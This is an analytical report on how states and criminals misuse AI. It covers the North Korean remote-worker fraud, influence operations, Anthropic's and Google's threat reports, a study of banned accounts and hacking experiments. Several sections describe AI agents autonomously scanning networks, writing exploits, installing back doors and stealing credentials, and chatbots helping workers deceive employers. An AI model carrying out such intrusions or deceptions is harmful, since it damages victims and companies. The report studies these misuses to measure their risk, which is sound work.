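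AI can still help an operation get its text into an outlet. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. This seems right for long articles in a foreign language, but it applies much less to the Russian operation, which got its credible text from human researchers.

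Google reported in May 2026 that it had not seen influence operators' Gemini-made content in circulation, though it could easily have missed some outside its own service. OpenAI had already found one probable exception. A Russian operator asked ChatGPT to modify an image that appeared to come from Gemini, and the image then became the banner of a Facebook page aimed at Kenya.

Even a high rating is not evidence of persuasion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion.

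### How the North Korean job scheme works

North Korea has thousands of IT workers, many of them based in China and Russia, who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names. The American government described the scheme in a May 2022 advisory, six months before ChatGPT appeared. It said that some workers earned more than $300,000 a year and that North Korea kept up to 90 percent of its overseas workers' wages. In 2024 a United Nations panel put the scheme's annual revenue at $250 million to $600 million.

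The worker first needs an identity, usually stolen or borrowed from a real person. Microsoft, which calls one group of these workers Jasper Sleet, reported in June 2025 that they used AI to put their own faces into stolen documents and to make their photographs look more professional. It had found a public online folder containing such photographs, résumés, instructions for getting hired and a record of payments.

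AI makes it easy to apply for many jobs. In a June 2025 case, OpenAI found users running scripts that produced résumés in bulk, each adapted to a job advertisement and with a consistent work history, education and references. OpenAI considered this behaviour consistent with the North Korean scheme but could not establish the users' nationality.

In an earlier OpenAI case, users asked ChatGPT for answers to technical and personal interview questions. Microsoft had seen workers try voice-changing software but not combine fake voice with fake video. Workers may not need that combination to get hired. In July 2024 the American security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews. The applicant used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered stock photograph, but the person on the screen was real. KnowBe4 discovered the deception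 when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

The employer normally posts a laptop to the worker's supposed home. A helper in the United States receives it, keeps it running and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the connection appears to be American. OpenAI saw users researching such set-ups, and a chatbot can explain the software, but a person still has to set up the laptop.

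Once hired, the workers have used ChatGPT to write code, answer colleagues and invent excuses for working at odd hours or avoiding video calls. Their wages often pass through the helper's bank account on the way abroad. Some workers also steal source code and threaten to publish it unless the employer pays. The AI developers' 2025 cases mostly concern getting and keeping the job and add little about payments or extortion.

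### What the court files establish

Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, hosted laptops for North Korean workers at her home from October 2020 to October 2023. The US Justice Department says the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea. The employers included a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a car maker. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home. She had shipped another 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Chapman pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

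The revenue figure is less precise than it looks. When prosecutors announced the charges in May 2024, they said the workers had earned at least $6.8 million. Between the charges and the sentence, the number of victims and the physical evidence changed much less than the revenue figure did.

In December 2024, prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a larger scheme that allegedly began in 2017, earned at least $88 million in about six years and included extortion over stolen source code. The defendants have not stood trial. In a third case, the scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and involved more than 100 American companies and the identities of more than 80 people. Prosecutors said it cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses.

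### How much of the scheme needs AI

Most of the methods used in the job fraud predate capable chatbots. ChatGPT was available for only the last 11 months of Chapman's three-year operation, and the $88 million scheme was well established before ChatGPT was released. Stolen identities, American helpers and borrowed bank accounts were enough to get workers hired at large companies, and the workers were competent enough to keep their jobs.

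Anthropic's August 2025 report described North Korean workers who held jobs at technology companies but seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited their number, and Anthropic argued that AI had removed that limit.

Anthropic could see these North Korean workers asking Claude for help with simple tasks, but the workers who rely on Claude most also leave the most evidence in Anthropic's records, so they may not be typical. A skilled programmer working several jobs at once might also hand over easy tasks to save time. The finding is good evidence that some weak workers could keep a job with AI, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating how many of the thousands of workers need AI to do so.

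If AI has removed the training limit, the number of workers or jobs per worker should have risen. The security company CrowdStrike reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had got into more than 320 companies in a year, an increase of 220 percent. Amazon's chief security officer said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Both figures fit Anthropic's argument, but employers had also become much better at looking for these applicants. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes no North Korean job case, but it covers only selected cases.

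Employers' performance records could provide a better test. If Anthropic is right, North Koreans hired before 2023 should have been able to write code during a live, supervised exercise, while many hired later should be unable to.

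## How much AI adds: account statistics, incident investigations and experiments

In October 2025, OpenAI said that attackers were bolting AI "onto old playbooks to move faster" and had gained no novel offensive capability from its models. Eleven months later, Anthropic said that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. Models improved in between, which may explain part of the difference, but the companies were also describing different kinds of uplift. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers anything they could not have found in public sources, while Anthropic asked how many skilled people an operation needs. Both claims would be true if attackers were using familiar methods with far fewer people.

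OpenAI's view fits the Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with known hacking groups. Their users had ChatGPT fix their tools and write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and did not even correct implausible contact details in the emails' signatures. OpenAI called the benefit "incremental efficiency". It could judge fairly well whether ChatGPT's answers contained anything new by comparing them with public material. It was less able to judge how much time the users saved, because they did most of their work elsewhere.

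A method that experts already know can also be new to the person using it. A novice who breaks into a network for the first time has gained a capability, even if a textbook describes every step. Anthropic counts this as uplift, but OpenAI does not count it as a novel capability.

Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth (roughly, how far an attacker can get inside unfamiliar systems). Its clearest examples involve criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One breach, an example of speed, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an example of scale, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI also added depth, because the criminals often did not understand the systems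 they had entered and left the AI to find the valuable data.

Anthropic has no record of the same criminals doing the same work without AI, so its claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. AI probably did reduce the need for skilled operators, but this judgement is not a reliable guide to how much.

It also reveals more about individuals than about states, which already employ skilled hackers. Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026 GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist, worked with Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it against at least four sites. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. Exploiting software flaws is an old technique, but help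 with developing a working exploit for an unknown flaw does more than save time.

### A worked example of labour savings

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hacking team needs 100 hours of human work for each attack, and AI replaces 90 of those hours. If nobody has to check the AI's work, the team needs 10 hours per attack. If checking takes one hour for every five hours replaced, it adds 18 hours, for a total of 28.

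| Invented example | No AI | AI, no checking | AI, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per attack | 100 | 10 | 28 |
| Reduction in labour | None | 10 times | About 3.6 times |
| Attacks possible in 2,800 hours | 28 | 280 | 100 |

Checking the AI's output therefore removes most of the advantage, even though AI still does 90 percent of the original work. The operators of GTG-1002 faced this extra effort when Claude gave them credentials that did not work.

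Neither labour figure measures whether more attacks succeed. Suppose one attack in ten succeeded before the team used AI. Its 28 attempts in 2,800 hours would produce an average of 2.8 successes. With AI and checking, the team could make 100 attempts in the same time. At the same success rate, 10 would succeed. But if AI made the attacks clumsier and only 2.8 percent succeeded, the team would be no better off.

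*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a separate measure for this called efficacy uplift, which is the expected probability of success with AI divided by the expected probability without it. In the example, efficacy uplift is 1 if the success rate stays at 10 percent and 0.28 if it falls to 2.8 percent.

Extra attempts also help some attackers more than others. A criminal who wants credit card numbers can attack a hundred shops and profit from whichever ones are weak, but a state team ordered to break into one ministry gains much less from being able to attack 99 other targets.

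### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of cases than the hand-picked ones in threat reports: 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts for such activity in that period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to analyse.

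The researchers summarized each account's activity, picked out the attack techniques, and matched them to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
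| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines in a breached network | 6.5% |

The typical banned user was building malicious software and trying to hide it from security products. Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts used Claude to move around inside a network. This misuse was much milder than that in Anthropic's September 2026 report, where AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations. The banned accounts are probably a better guide to ordinary misuse, while the case reports better show what the most ambitious attackers can do.

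Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added the parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would appear harmless.

Guru and colleagues warn that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It is also an imperfect measure of uplift, since a dangerous actor with important victims can score highly even if Claude added little. GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. The researchers attribute its score to the way it used agents to link the techniques into one operation.

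The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. The techniques attackers used changed less. Observations of attackers looking for accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9 percent and those of automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while those of attackers building tools and other capabilities fell by 12 percent. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. These figures suggest a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but a smaller one than the rise in risk scores implies.

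None of these figures can be used to calculate a rate of state misuse. Apart from GTG-1002, the study does not identify or count state-linked accounts. It also treats each account as one actor, although a single actor can have many, as the Iranian units in GTG-34007 did. It covers only people whom Anthropic caught.

The most careful state groups may never appear in account statistics. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google suspects UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group, of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This would leave developers with no account to ban.

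### Google's judgements on autonomous attacks

Investigators who respond to break-ins can examine the victim's systems as well as the attacker's prompts. In September 2026, Google described a case that its Mandiant investigators had traced to an attacker who was probably after money. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. Without an operator, the agents scanned for weaknesses, solved technical problems and changed network addresses. The campaign took under six hours to plan, build and run, and captured thousands of credentials.

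Google still had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, SiliconANGLE reported. The Chinese group that had tried to design an automated system with Gemini had got no further than trying to build it. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Google's research described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to full autonomy. Earlier in the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had similarly found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed.

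Google changed its assessment on 16 November, when it reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end, using a system they named exploit_agent. According to Otto, the system continuously compared widely used software before and after security updates, worked out which flaw each update had fixed, wrote code to exploit it, and launched the attack automatically. Investigators also found scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing back doors.

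People still built the system and gave it access to AI models. A configuration file contained instructions in Russian for where to enter the access keys. "Fully automated" therefore describes how the attack ran and does not mean that AI decided to start a hacking campaign.

Google does not allege a state link or name a group, and its evidence that the attackers spoke Russian comes from comments in the code. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. A Russian intelligence service might well be interested in French media, but entertainment sites are less obvious targets. One of the scripts deleted back doors left by rival attackers, which is what a criminal who wanted sole use of a hacked server would do.

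The main difference is that in the September case a person broke into the first organisation before the agents took over, whereas exploit_agent found and used its own ways in. That is a significant advance, because writing a working exploit used to take scarce skill. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Google describing a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed". One operation is enough to show that autonomous attacks happen, but not how reliably they work, and Otto reports no success rate.

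The same report also contains mixed evidence. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a common web programming language, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably written them. But Google counted 22 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026.

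The zero-day count is useful because it measures real attacks, not prompts. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI, and a single month may be unusual. However, at least one zero-day exploit has been linked directly to AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced in May 2026 that the company had found an attacker with an exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding the exploit may have prevented that. OpenAI's 2025 statement may still be correct about its own models and the cases it had seen, but it is now out of date as a general description of what AI offers attackers.

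These advances may help criminals more than spies, at least at first. The tools in Google's November report work quickly but leave obvious traces. Such traces matter little to a thief who will be gone in six hours, but they could ruin an espionage operation that must stay hidden for months. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to favour attacks that are too fast for defenders. He also said, in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, that all these groups' operations had benefited from AI. As the title suggests, this is a working assumption, and Google has not measured the benefit for each group.

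### Whether AI replaces skill

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who works for none of these AI developers, defends the stronger claim about uplift. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he compares AI with the ready-made hacking tools that "script kiddies" used without understanding them. Those tools increased the number of people who could carry out attacks, and Schneier thinks AI is increasing it dramatically. He adds that most current AI systems, not just the most advanced, can carry out attacks automatically.

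*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026) looked for this change in data from the cybercrime underground and mostly did not find it. Criminals were using AI to automate logistics and to run simple, low-profit schemes such as click fraud. They were not widely using it to do specialised hacking beyond their own skills, for which they already relied on old scripts and exploits. The paper suggests that AI's largest effect on cybercrime could be indirect, if layoffs push skilled programmers into it.

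Both sides accept that unskilled attackers already have ready-made tools. If a criminal can download a working program, a chatbot that writes a similar one adds little. This is a good objection to claims about chatbots but a weaker one to claims about agents, because a downloaded program does one job, while an agent can try something else when the first method fails. The study's data are early and come from criminals, so they cannot rule out a later change or a different pattern among state-linked groups. Kevin Beaumont and Dan Tentler, who criticised Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, were likewise responding to a case from 2025.

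### Experiments on hacking with AI

A randomised trial can provide the comparison that threat reports lack. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, tested how access to AI affected non-experts. Its 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Some of the tasks were too hard for novices, and even for fairly advanced users, working with 2025 chatbots.

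RAND then tested an agent, Claude Code, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck. The test was of the agent rather than of novices, but it is strong evidence that a user's lack of skill matters much less when the model can run the tools itself.

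Results from two hacking contests are more mixed. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 participants an AI assistant during a 24-hour university contest. Experts wrote detailed prompts, while many novices wrote poor ones or kept repeating a question, hoping for a better answer. The researchers concluded that the participants often limited what the model could achieve. They also ran 12 combinations of agents and models on the same challenges without human players. The best combination would have come second in the contest and cost $96.32, though picking the best of 12 afterwards somewhat overstates the agents' ability.

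In the other contest, run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 worked without them. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, but less-skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). This conflicts with RAND's finding that agents need little skilled guidance. Newer models may explain the difference, or the contest may have been harder. The Hack The Box teams were also not randomly assigned to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

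*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) used a more realistic setting, a live university network with about 8,000 computers. An agent system called ARTEMIS found more vulnerabilities than nine of the ten professionals it competed with. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But 18 percent of its submissions were invalid, so someone would have had to check them all. Because of this checking, which the invented example above also involved, the difference in hourly price is a poor measure of the labour saved.

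### How far the experiments apply to state teams

State hacking teams are more skilled than most of these participants. Of the 41 people in the university contest, 34 were undergraduates, and RAND deliberately studied less-skilled attackers. If the Hack The Box result holds more widely, a professional state team might gain more than these novices did, because it would give the AI better instructions and notice mistakes sooner.

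The tasks differ too, because a contest challenge always has a solution, while a well-defended ministry may have no usable weakness. Contestants also don't need to hide or keep their access for a year. RAND points out that such tests leave out the help AI gives defenders. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can do many technical parts of an attack cheaply, but weak evidence that a state team will succeed more often against a serious target.

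*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a risk model to estimate how much AI increases the efficacy of cyberattacks. In almost every scenario, the estimated increase was larger with a future AI that had mastered the standard tests than with the best AI available at the time. The exception was espionage by the most capable attackers, in practice the leading state services, for whom the future AI added about as much as the existing one.

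These are modelled estimates, but arithmetic offers one possible explanation. A team that already succeeds in 80 percent of its operations can have an efficacy uplift of at most 1.25, because its success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, whereas a team that succeeds in 5 percent could in principle have an uplift of 20. The leading services may therefore gain less from succeeding more often than from running more operations with the same staff.
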